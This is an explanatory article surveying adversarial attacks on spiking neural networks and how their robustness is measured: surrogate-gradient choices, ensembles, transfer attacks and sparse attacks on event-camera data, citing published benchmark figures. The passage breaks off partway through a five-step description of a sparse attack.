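# Adversarial robustness of spiking neural networks and its cost in accuracy

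## Spiking neurons, adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose units send each other binary pulses, called spikes, over a sequence of time steps. The units of a conventional artificial neural network (ANN) send continuous values instead. Both kinds can learn to classify images, and an attacker can make either kind misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a network keeps classifying correctly when an attacker chooses the alterations.

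SNNs attract interest mainly because they can use less energy than ANNs. When a neuromorphic chip, whose design imitates networks of biological neurons, receives a spike, it only has to look up a weight and add it, whereas an ANN multiplies two high-precision numbers. Most spiking units are also silent most of the time. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) lists uses where power is scarce: drones running on light batteries, robots, nerve implants, and audio processing on less than a milliwatt. When Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020) looked at the security of neuromorphic systems in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, they found only a few earlier studies of attacks on SNNs.

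It is unclear how much a real attacker would gain. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that few people have a financial motive to make a self-driving car misread a road sign, although papers often use that example. But they give another reason to study attacks, which applies to any sensor or robot that must work unattended. A system that fails once in a billion random trials will almost certainly pass a million of them, just as a system that never fails would. An attack is more likely to expose the difference because it searches for the failure directly.

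### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The standard spiking unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. Its one internal variable is the membrane potential V, which rises with input and leaks away over time. The model goes back to 1907, when Louis Lapicque ran current through the nerve of a frog's leg, timed the twitch, and concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a capacitor with a resistor across it. Simulations use a version in discrete time steps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

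V(t+1) = λ R(t) + (1 − λ) I(t+1)

S(t+1) = 1 if V(t+1) > θ, and 0 otherwise

R(t) = 0 if S(t) = 1, and V(t) otherwise

The first line describes leak and integration. The neuron keeps a share λ of its old potential and adds the new input I, a weighted sum of the signals from the previous layer. In the second line, the neuron fires (S = 1) if the potential has passed the threshold θ. The third line resets the potential to zero after a spike. Details vary between papers. For instance, Eshraghian and colleagues absorb the factor (1 − λ) into the weights and subtract θ after a spike instead of setting the potential to zero.

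An attacker can sometimes halve the number of spikes such a neuron fires by lowering its input by less than 5%. Suppose λ and θ are both 0.5 and V starts at zero, so that V(t+1) = 0.5 V(t) + 0.5 I until the neuron fires. A constant input of 0.69 brings the potential to 0.345 at step 1 and 0.5175 at step 2, when the neuron fires. If an attacker lowers the input by 8/255, or eight brightness levels on the usual 8-bit scale, the potential reaches only about 0.494 at step 2, and the neuron doesn't fire until step 3. Over four steps, the original input produces two spikes (at steps 2 and 4) and the lowered input produces one.

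With an input of 0.9, the same cut would have changed nothing, because the neuron fires at steps 2 and 4 either way. Because of the threshold, a small change in input either leaves the spikes unchanged or adds, removes or moves a whole spike. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trace much of SNNs' vulnerability to neurons whose potential is close to the threshold.

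### From image to spikes to class

A photograph has no time dimension, so the network needs a rule for presenting it over T steps, often 4 or 8. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes the two most common rules. One of them, direct encoding, scales each pixel value x to between 0 and 1 and feeds that same real number to the network at every step. The first layer of neurons turns the input into spikes, so only the input is non-binary.

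In Poisson encoding, a pixel of brightness x spikes independently at each step with probability x. A pixel of brightness 0.69 spikes in 69% of steps on average, but its observed rate over eight steps has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the same image rarely produces the same input to the network twice.

Event cameras, whose pixels each report changes in brightness and otherwise stay silent, produce spike-like data without any such conversion.

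At the other end, the network averages its output over the time steps:

f(x) = (1/T) · [o(1) + o(2) + … + o(T)]

Here o(t) is the vector of class outputs at step t, and the predicted class is the one with the largest average output. If the output units spike, this is the class whose unit spikes most. Eshraghian and colleagues note that several of the most accurate models output continuous values instead of spikes at the last layer, which helps accuracy but means the network is not fully spiking.

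### Training through a step function

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A training program measures the error with a loss function, uses the chain rule to calculate how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For a spiking neuron, one factor in the chain rule is the derivative of the spike with respect to the membrane potential. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) explains that because the spike is a step function of the potential, this derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is ill defined. The chain rule multiplies its factors together, so a zero derivative prevents any learning signal from passing through the neuron.

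At step 2, the example neuron's potential equals 0.75 I, so it fires whenever I exceeds two thirds. At I = 0.69, the true derivative of the spike with respect to the input is zero, even though lowering I by 6/255 is enough to remove the spike.

The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The forward pass keeps the real, all-or-nothing spikes, and only the backward pass replaces the missing derivative with a smooth bump centred on the threshold. One common choice is the derivative of an arctangent,

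g(u) = α / (2 [1 + (παu/2)²]), with u = V − θ,

where α sets how sharp the bump is. With α = 2, g is almost exactly 1 for the example neuron at step 2 and about 0.29 for a neuron whose potential is zero. The chain rule now gives the example spike a sensitivity of roughly 0.75 to its input (ignoring the reset), and the sign is informative: lowering the input should remove the spike. A sharper bump follows the step more closely but falls to almost nothing for most neurons, and a flatter one reaches more neurons at the price of a less faithful gradient.

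A neuron's potential at each time step depends on the step before, so the gradient must pass backwards through time as well as through the layers. Backpropagation through time unrolls the network into one copy per time step, with shared weights, and applies the chain rule to the whole unrolled network. It must store every neuron's state at every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps, T.

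Surrogate gradients work well in practice, but the theory behind them came later. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) compares them with methods that have a firmer theoretical basis and apply to neurons that fire at random. Averaging over this randomness smooths the loss, so a gradient can be computed. Another approach avoids surrogate gradients by training an ANN and converting it into an SNN, treating the ANN's continuous activations as firing rates. But the conversion is approximate and typically needs many time steps, which reduces the energy savings.

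### Attacks that follow the gradient

Liang and colleagues describe a gradient attack as almost the same procedure as training, except that after the forward and backward passes it updates the input instead of the weights. An attacker targeting an SNN therefore also needs a surrogate gradient, which can differ from the one used in training.

Formally, an adversarial example solves a constrained maximisation. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for

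x′ = the image that maximises L(f(x′), y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where L is the loss and every pixel stays within the valid brightness range. The number ε is the perturbation budget. This limit on the largest change to any single pixel goes by the name of the L∞ norm, and SNN papers commonly set ε = 8/255. High loss is a stand-in for what the attacker wants, which is a wrong class: any wrong class in an untargeted attack, one particular class in a targeted attack.

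Carlini and colleagues concede that such norm limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to respect them. They defend the limits as precise enough to test against, and add that a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The reason such small changes do so much damage is easiest to see in a single linear unit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that if each of n inputs moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so n is 3,072. With ε = 8/255, the output can shift by about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size does far less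 harm because its contributions cancel on average.

That argument leads directly to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel up or down by ε, using the gradient to choose the direction that should raise the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the change that raises the loss most when no pixel may move by more than ε. For other models it is an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a conventional network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST's handwritten digits when they were altered this way with a large ε of 0.25.

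Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

Here η is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also trained networks on PGD images, a defence known as adversarial training. Their evidence comes from conventional networks, whose gradients are far more reliable than the surrogate gradients of an SNN, so the conjecture may not hold for SNNs.

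Even on conventional networks, PGD has the practical weakness that its step size η must be chosen by hand. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets the step size automatically. APGD starts with a step of 2ε and adds momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous one. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress at iterations 22, 41 and 57, and then more often. At each checkpoint, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

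Across the conventional networks in their comparison, APGD gave a modest average gain over the best fixed-step version of PGD, lowering robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00% with the same loss function. The larger benefit is that a badly chosen step size can no longer make a weak defence look strong.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. FGSM, PGD and APGD are white-box attacks when the attacker runs them on the target network itself.

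In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target's weights. They train a substitute network, compute adversarial examples on it, and rely on the target misclassifying them too. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and 64% under transfer. Liu and colleagues also found the transfer attack weaker against an undefended spiking network (CIFAR-10, VGG-11 architecture, T = 8, direct encoding, ε = 8/255). Fifty steps of white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.00%, while examples from a substitute with the same design but a different random seed reduced it to 7.38%.

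A query-based black-box attack sends inputs to the target network and uses the outputs to choose its next inputs. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square patches at random positions, guided by the network's output scores, and uses no gradients. This makes it a useful check for gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker although harmful inputs still exist. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if Square Attack beats PGD on a network, PGD has missed some harmful inputs and the network is less robust than the PGD figure suggests.

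Carlini and colleagues insist that a defence be judged by white-box attacks adapted to it, following the principle from cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. Fresh random numbers, such as those in Poisson encoding, may stay unknown to the attacker as long as their distribution is public.

### Reading a robustness figure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images on which the attack produces a wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues warn that papers calculate ASR differently, with many counting only images the network classified correctly before the attack and others counting all images. For example, a clean accuracy of 78.69% and an ASR of 88.44% imply a robust accuracy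 of 9.1% under the first convention and 11.6% under the second.

Robust accuracy measured by attacking a network is always an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because nobody can test every permitted alteration of an image, and another attack might succeed where this one failed. Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with Square Attack and one other method, and ran the set on more than 50 published defences for conventional networks. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

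A robust accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the perturbation budget ε, the attack and its number of iterations. At ε = 0 robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. Liu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained SNN (CIFAR-10, VGG-11, T = 8, direct encoding, ε = 8/255) and found a robust accuracy of 17.18% after 10 steps of PGD, 14.46% after 30 and 14.06% after 50.

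The measured robustness of an SNN also depends on how the attacker approximates the gradient, which can matter more than the number of iterations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attacked a single adversarially trained network (CIFAR-10, SEWResNet19 architecture, T = 4, ε = 8/255) with 100 iterations of APGD and changed only the gradient approximation. The attack success rate ranged from 63.94% to 84.06%, and was 75.38% with the surrogate used in training, the obvious default. Replacing APGD with their own optimiser raised the highest rate to 88.44%. A paper that reported only the weakest of these attacks would have made the network look much more robust than it is.

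In this literature, "trade-off" means losing clean accuracy to gain robust accuracy. In the VGG-11 experiments of Liu and colleagues, the undefended SNN had a clean accuracy of 90.85% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under 50-step PGD. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about one point, to 89.81%, and raised robust accuracy against that attack to 14.06%.

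## Computing attack gradients through spikes

An attacker can use a surrogate gradient to backpropagate from a spiking network's loss to its input, but the resulting gradient is sometimes all zeros or points in a poor direction. If the input consists of spikes, the attacker also cannot simply add a small real number to it. Researchers have replaced the spike's missing derivative in many ways since 2020, and the choice of replacement can change an attack's success rate on the same network from under 20% to over 90%.

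### Empty gradients and binary inputs

Liang and colleagues used a rectangular surrogate:

g(V) = 1/a if |V − θ| ≤ a/2, and 0 otherwise

Only neurons whose potential lies within a/2 of the threshold pass any gradient back. A pixel therefore receives a gradient only if an unbroken chain of such neurons links it to the output, and in many images no pixel has such a chain. In networks trained with a mean squared error loss, the gradient at the start of the attack was zero everywhere for 436 of 500 MNIST digits, 103 of 500 CIFAR-10 images, and 130 of 500 samples from N-MNIST, a version of MNIST recorded with an event camera. Increasing a lets more neurons pass gradients but makes the approximation less accurate, so it cannot fully solve the problem.

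Event recordings raise a further difficulty, because each input element is either 0 or 1 and the gradient is a real number. Liang and colleagues handle this with a gradient-to-spike converter, which works in three steps:

1. It scales the absolute gradients to between 0 and 1 and keeps each element with that probability. On N-MNIST this discarded more than 96% of the non-zero elements, which keeps the change to the input small.
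2. It reduces each surviving gradient to its sign, +1 or −1.
3. It drops any change that would leave the binary range, such as adding a spike where one already exists.

If the whole gradient is zero, a second component, the restricted spike flipper, flips each input element with a small fixed probability γ. The attack then computes the gradient again for the changed input. A large γ disturbs the input too much, while a very small one may leave it in the region where the gradient is zero. The recommended value is 0.05.

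The method also works on ordinary images under Poisson encoding. The attacker computes a change of −1, 0 or +1 for every pixel at every time step, averages each pixel's changes over the steps and adds the result to the pixel's brightness.

Some networks still resisted targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached its chosen class in 99.72% of attempts on a network trained with mean squared error, but in only 40.51% on one trained with cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification. In such networks on N-MNIST, Liang and colleagues found that the second-to-last layer fired more and more as the attack went on, until its spike count stopped changing and random flips no longer helped. They raised that layer's firing threshold while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the original network. Targeted success on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose to about 100%, so the cross-entropy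 network had looked robust only because the attack was getting stuck.

This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that SNNs are inherently more robust than ANNs. They found that SNNs needed larger perturbations than ANNs of the same structure, and that fewer than 12% of the examples computed on ANNs fooled the SNNs. But the attack on the SNNs used sampled, rounded and occasionally random gradients, whereas the attack on the ANNs used exact ones, so the SNNs could have needed larger perturbations because the attack on them was less precise.

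### Differentiating firing rates

Another approach ignores individual spikes and differentiates each neuron's firing rate over the T steps:

r = (1/T) · [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(T)]

Ding and colleagues (2022) introduced backward pass through rate (BPTR). *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2023) describes it as running the real spiking network in the forward pass and treating each layer in the backward pass as a function from input firing rates to output firing rates. The derivative is 1 for each neuron that fired at least once and 0 for the others. Because no gradient is propagated through time, errors in the surrogate cannot build up from one time step to the next.

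The drawback is that BPTR misses silent neurons that are close to firing. Suppose the earlier example neuron, with λ and θ both 0.5, receives a constant input of 0.52. Over four steps its potential climbs to 0.26, 0.39, 0.455 and 0.4875, so it never fires and BPTR assigns it a derivative of zero. Yet raising the input by 8/255 would produce a spike at step 4. An arctangent surrogate with α = 2 would pass almost the full gradient at that step because the potential is close to the threshold.

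BPTR gives a stronger attack than an ordinary surrogate on some networks and a weaker one on others. Özdenizci and Legenstein attacked several VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 (T = 8, one-step FGSM, ε = 8/255). They had converted one of these from an ANN trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 71.50% when the attacker used the training surrogate and 46.68% under BPTR. BPTR was the weaker attack on SNN-RAT, an adversarially trained network from Ding and colleagues, where robust accuracy was 45.01% with the training surrogate and 51.46% under BPTR.

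Bu and colleagues (2023) proposed another rate-based method, rate gradient approximation (RGA). Against the same TRADES network, 20 steps of PGD left a robust accuracy of 62.03% with the training surrogate but only 26.51% with RGA. RGA did much worse when Lun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, ran PGD against a spiking transformer on ImageNet photographs with ε = 8/255. It succeeded on 2.84% of images, while the training surrogate succeeded on 99.89%, so testing with RGA alone would have made the transformer look almost invulnerable.

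HART, by Hao and colleagues (2024), combines rate information with the timing of spikes. Its attacks on the transformer succeeded on 99.98% of images. Its advantage is clearest on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10, T = 4, PGD, ε = 8/255). There, Lun and colleagues measured success rates of 28.23% for the training surrogate, 46.50% for RGA and 59.56% for HART.

### Fitting the surrogate to the network

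Inference does not use the surrogate from training, so an attacker who has copied a network's structure and weights may still not know which surrogate it was trained with. RGA and HART therefore use their own surrogates, but they apply the same ones to every network. Lun and colleagues instead derive the surrogate from the network under attack. Their potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) sets its width from the spread of the membrane potentials.

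The derivation starts by nudging a potential V up and down by the same amount and checking whether the spike changes. With h as the step function, z as a random number and δ as a scale for the nudge, the estimated slope is

G = z · [h(V + zδ − θ) − h(V − zδ − θ)] / (2δ)

If the nudge is smaller than the distance to the threshold, both terms in the bracket agree and G is zero. If it is larger, exactly one of them is a spike and G equals |z|/(2δ). Lun and colleagues draw z from a standard normal distribution and set δ to σ, the standard deviation of the membrane potentials, so that the nudges are about as large as the differences that occur in the network anyway. Averaging G over z then gives a bell curve centred on the threshold:

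g(V) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(V − θ)² / (2σ²))

Suppose a neuron's potential is zero and its threshold is 0.5. If the potentials have a standard deviation of 0.2, g is about 0.09 and the neuron passes little gradient. If the standard deviation is 0.5, g is about 0.48, because the potential is now only one standard deviation below the threshold.

The derivation relies on an approximation that is most accurate when V is near the average potential. But most neurons fire far less than half the time, so the average is well below the threshold, while the neurons that matter to an attacker are near it. Most of the gradient then comes from neurons just below the threshold, which tends to drive firing rates up until the gradient saturates. Lun and colleagues correct for this by shifting the bell curve right by 0.5σ. They chose the size of the shift by experiment. Attack success rose as the shift grew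 from zero and fell when it became too large.

Six copies of a ResNet-18 were trained on CIFAR-10, each with a different surrogate, and attacked with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Attacks using PDSG succeeded on 79.56% to 84.68% of images. On the five copies trained with conventional surrogates, attacks using the training surrogate succeeded on only 29.25% to 73.03%, and in three of those five cases a different conventional surrogate worked better. Knowing the training surrogate therefore helps an attacker less than one might expect, because a surrogate that trains the weights well does not necessarily give the best gradient for the input.

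PDSG's lead shrinks when the attack takes many steps. Against the undefended ResNet-18, PGD at ε = 8/255 succeeded on 99.81% of images with the training surrogate and 100% with PDSG. On the adversarially trained version, PDSG reached 62.16%, slightly ahead of HART. At the smaller budget of 2/255, PDSG sometimes fell behind. On a VGG-11 network (CIFAR-10, PGD), it succeeded on 39.20% of images, compared with 41.07% for the training surrogate and 48.12% for HART. Wang, Zhao and colleagues later tried to adapt the attack to the network with a surrogate, ASSG, and an optimiser, SA-PGD.

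### Seven surrogates on the same networks

In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of surrogate alone affects attack success. They ran APGD with seven surrogates, changing only the function used in the backward pass. All networks used direct encoding, and the success rates cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

Some of the seven surrogates differ mainly in how fast they fall away from the threshold. The arctangent function among them, 1/(1 + π²(V − θ)²), is the one given earlier with α = 2. At a distance of 1 from the threshold, it is at about 9% of its peak, while the sigmoid surrogate is still at about 79%. The sigmoid therefore gives neurons far from firing almost as much weight as neurons about to fire. The "erfc" surrogate is the same bell curve as PDSG, but with a width set by hand and no shift.

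The table gives the attack success rates that Xu and colleagues report for undefended networks. SEW ResNet is a residual network designed for spikes. The CIFAR-10 columns use ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). The ImageNet column uses ε = 0.0062 because nearly every surrogate succeeds at the larger ε.

| Surrogate | VGG-16 trained directly, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 converted from an ANN, CIFAR-10 | SEW ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SEW ResNet-18, ImageNet |
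|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 79.7% |
| Erfc | 90.6% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 69.9% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 72.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 41.7% | 64.3% | 61.2% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 90.2% | 85.1% | 43.8% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 21.8% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 83.5% | 83.0% | 67.4% |

Arctangent is the safest choice in this table, since it is always at or near the top. The ranking of the others varies by network. The piecewise exponential surrogate is nearly useless on the directly trained VGG-16 but the best of the seven on ImageNet. Fast sigmoid is the worst on one VGG-16 and does well on the other, although the two share an architecture and a dataset. The function's shape alone cannot explain this difference. The scale of the potentials in each network probably matters too, which would fit the reasoning behind PDSG.

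The choice of surrogate gradient still matters after adversarial training. Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with extra images from a generative model, which lowered its clean accuracy to 66.8%. APGD at ε = 0.031 succeeded on 34.1% of images with the fast sigmoid surrogate and on 56.0% with the rectangular one, which had been mediocre against undefended networks. The gap was wider for HIRE-SNN, a defence that adds crafted noise to the input during training. On CIFAR-100, the success rate against a HIRE-trained VGG-11 was 26.2% with the worst surrogate and 95.9% with the best. Both attacks are white-box APGD, so that description alone is not enough to interpret a reported success rate.

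### Trying many gradients on every image

Since nobody can tell in advance which surrogate will work, Özdenizci and Legenstein run the same attack many times with different gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives every run. With u = V − θ, their ensemble contains 19 variants:

- a triangle, max(0, w − |u|)/w², with width w = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3;
- an exponential, d · exp(−s|u|), with height d = 0.3 or 1 and steepness s = 0.5, 1 or 2;
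- a rectangle, 1/w where |u| < w/2 and 0 elsewhere, with w = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4;
- BPTR;
- straight-through estimation, which sets the derivative of every spike to 1;
- a conversion-based gradient, which replaces the spiking neurons in the backward pass with ReLU, a standard ANN activation that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

The surrogate width that gives the strongest attack differs between networks. All of the networks in the comparison were trained with a triangle surrogate of width w = 1. Under one-step FGSM (CIFAR-10, VGG-11, T = 8, ε = 8/255), SNN-RAT kept 82.20% robust accuracy when the attack used a triangle half as wide as in training, so the attack barely worked, but only 39.27% when the triangle was twice as wide. For a network converted from an adversarially trained ANN, the narrow triangle gave the stronger attack, with 39.25% robust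 accuracy compared with 74.36% for the wide one.

The height of the exponential, d, also affects robust accuracy. On SNN-RAT with s = 1, robust accuracy was 36.91% at d = 0.3 and 41.63% at d = 1. If every path from input to output crossed the same number of spikes, d would only scale the gradient by a constant, which would not affect FGSM because it uses only the gradient's sign. But a path can also run through a neuron's reset into the next time step, which adds another factor of d, so changing d changes the weight of such paths relative to others.

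Different gradients also succeed on different images. The best single variant reduced SNN-RAT's robust accuracy to 36.91%, and the full ensemble reduced it to 32.80%. Using only the best surrogate for each network would have missed the additional images that the ensemble attacked successfully.

Under 20 steps of PGD at the same budget, the ANN trained with TRADES had a robust accuracy of 32.94%. The SNN converted from it scored 62.03% when the attacker used only the training surrogate, but 19.65% under the ensemble. The 62.03% was therefore mostly due to the attack failing. Özdenizci and Legenstein acknowledge that the tests on the two networks are not equivalent. The attacker gets 19 attempts at each image on the SNN and one on the ANN, so the ensemble figure does not prove that the SNN is less robust.

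Xu and colleagues' Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation (MDSE) attack changes surrogates as it runs, instead of running a separate attack with each. At each iteration, it takes a trial step with every surrogate and keeps the step that raises the loss most. Xu and colleagues tested it on a pair of adversarially trained ResNet-18 SNNs (CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031), counting an image as a success only if it fooled both. MDSE succeeded on 23.2% of images with arctangent alone and 29.7% with all seven surrogates. But the best surrogate at each step is not always the best over a whole attack, and going from four surrogates to five slightly lowered the success rate.

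### Transfer between spiking and conventional networks

An attacker can avoid the spike's derivative by computing the adversarial example on an ANN, provided that the example also fools the spiking network. Xu and colleagues tested how well examples transferred between 12 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 0.031 and recorded the best result of four attacks for each pair. The networks included convolutional networks, spiking networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

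Convolutional networks worked very well as substitutes for SNNs converted from them. Adversarial examples computed on a conventional ResNet fooled its converted spiking version (T = 10) 99.1% of the time, probably because the two networks share weights. Among directly trained SNNs, examples from the same ResNet fooled a spiking VGG-16 67.2% of the time but a SEW ResNet only 15.2% of the time. Few examples transferred between SNNs and vision transformers. At most 10.1% of the examples from any SNN fooled a transformer, and between 8.1% and 21.9% of those from transformers fooled an SNN.

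Further training after conversion weakens the link to the original ANN. Özdenizci and Legenstein fine-tuned their converted networks as SNNs. For a network converted from a normally trained ANN (CIFAR-10, VGG-11, PGD, ε = 8/255), robust accuracy was 21.99% against adversarial examples computed on the ANN and 0.74% against the white-box ensemble. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet, the figures were 48.12% and 1.40%. Attacking the source ANN is a quick first test for a converted network, but it cannot replace an attack that uses gradients from the SNN.

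An attacker who knows both networks can use MDSE to largely defeat a defence based on low transfer, in which an SNN and a transformer run side by side and an answer is trusted only when they agree. MDSE adds up the two networks' gradients, giving each network a separate weight at each pixel and adjusting the weights at every iteration. Against a large vision transformer paired with a SEW ResNet on CIFAR-10, MDSE fooled both networks on 96.8% of images, while the best attack computed on only one of them fooled both on 12.5%.

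### Networks trained without end-to-end gradients

Some SNNs learn without backpropagating a global error through their own weights. Ordinary backpropagation sends the error from each layer to the one before it through the transpose of the forward weight matrix, which is biologically implausible and awkward for training on a chip. Lin and Sengupta (2025) study three alternatives in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*. Feedback alignment replaces the transposed weights with fixed random matrices. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through a separate random matrix. Local error learning gives each layer its own loss, computed from a random readout of its spikes.

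SNNs trained with alternatives to backpropagation learn reasonably well. On CIFAR-10, a small feedforward convolutional SNN reached 74.50% clean accuracy with backpropagation, 71.16% with feedback alignment, 68.20% with direct feedback alignment and 63.20% with local errors. If an attacker computes the input gradient with the alternative rule used in training, that gradient is misleading and makes the network look more robust than the one trained with backpropagation. With direct feedback alignment, for instance, the signal that reaches the first layer contains no information about how later layers use that layer's spikes.

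Lin and Sengupta confirmed this by replacing the transposed matrices in an ordinary backward pass with random ones, one layer at a time. FGSM became weaker with each replacement, although the forward network stayed the same.

A white-box attacker can solve this problem by copying the forward weights into a second network with the same structure, running ordinary backpropagation through time with a surrogate gradient, and feeding the resulting images to the original network. This hybrid attack was more effective than attacks using the training rule's own gradients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of gestures recorded with an event camera. It also worked on ANNs trained by the same local rules, so the apparent robustness came from the random feedback rather than the spikes.

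The networks may be even less robust than these results suggest. Lin and Sengupta used only three steps of PGD, with a step size of 0.07. That is larger than the perturbation budget in their CIFAR-10 tests, which ranged from 8/255 to 16/255, so the attack could not make fine adjustments.

### Reporting the worst case

Anyone testing an SNN should attack it with several gradient approximations and report the worst result. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, warn that attacking with only the training surrogate, a common practice, can make a network seem more robust than it is. They use the surrogate ensemble instead, and add RGA in their tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

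An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under attacks from every gradient tested, as in the ensemble. The lowest robust accuracy from any single gradient still counts images that the network would misclassify under another. The gradients tested should include surrogates both narrower and wider than the one used in training, and at least one method based on firing rates. If the network learned by a local rule, the attacker's backward pass should use the real forward weights.

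An attack that uses several surrogate gradients still needs a strong optimiser. Against SNN-RAT (CIFAR-10, VGG-11, T = 8, ε = 8/255), 7 steps of PGD with the training surrogate alone left 21.16% robust accuracy. The ensemble lowered this to 13.47% with 7 steps of PGD and 10.06% with 20. A targeted version of APGD, which tries each of the nine wrong classes in turn, lowered it to 7.69%.

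## Attacks on event-camera data and spike timing

Each event from an event camera consists of a pixel position, a time and a polarity (brighter or darker). Before classification, software usually sorts the events into time bins, often ten, and makes one frame per bin. An integer frame stores the number of events at each pixel and polarity. A binary frame stores only whether there were any, and most neuromorphic chips accept only binary frames.

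Each element of a binary event frame is 0 or 1, so an attacker can only add an event by turning a 0 into a 1 or delete one by turning a 1 into a 0. Doing both at the same pixel, in different time steps, moves an event in time. A perturbation budget such as 8/255 therefore has no meaning for binary frames. Researchers run FGSM and PGD with a small ε on integer frames, but the attacked frames then contain fractional event counts, which no camera could record.

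### Budgets for events

The simplest budget limits the number of elements that the attacker changes, known as the ℓ0 norm of the perturbation. For attacks that only move spikes, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, define three budgets:

- B∞ limits the shift of any single spike, in time bins.
- B1 limits the sum of all shifts.
- B0 limits the number of spikes moved.

Suppose a pixel has spikes in bins 2, 5 and 8, and the attacker moves the first to bin 3 and the last to bin 6. The largest shift is 2 bins, the total shift is 3 bins, and the attacker has moved 2 spikes. The ℓ0 norm of the same change is 4, since each move empties one bin and fills another.

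### Adding and deleting as few events as possible

The sparse dynamic attack (SDA) flips elements of binary frames until the network misclassifies them, then undoes the flips it did not need. Lun and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, alongside PDSG, their surrogate fitted to the network under attack. The attack tries to reduce the margin between the correct class y and its strongest rival to zero:

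L = max( f(x)_y − max over i ≠ y of f(x)_i , 0 )

It works in five steps:

1. Backpropagate the margin to every input element, using PDSG. Each element allows only one change (+1 for a 0, −1 for a 1), so keep only the elements where that change should lower the margin.
2. Select the k elements with the largest gradients, where k grows by 10 at every iteration.
3. Flip each selected element separately, run the network and measure how much the margin really changes. This check is necessary because a gradient describes very small changes, and a flip is a change of a whole unit.
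4. Apply the flips that lowered the margin and return to step 1, until the network misclassifies the input or 500 iterations have passed.
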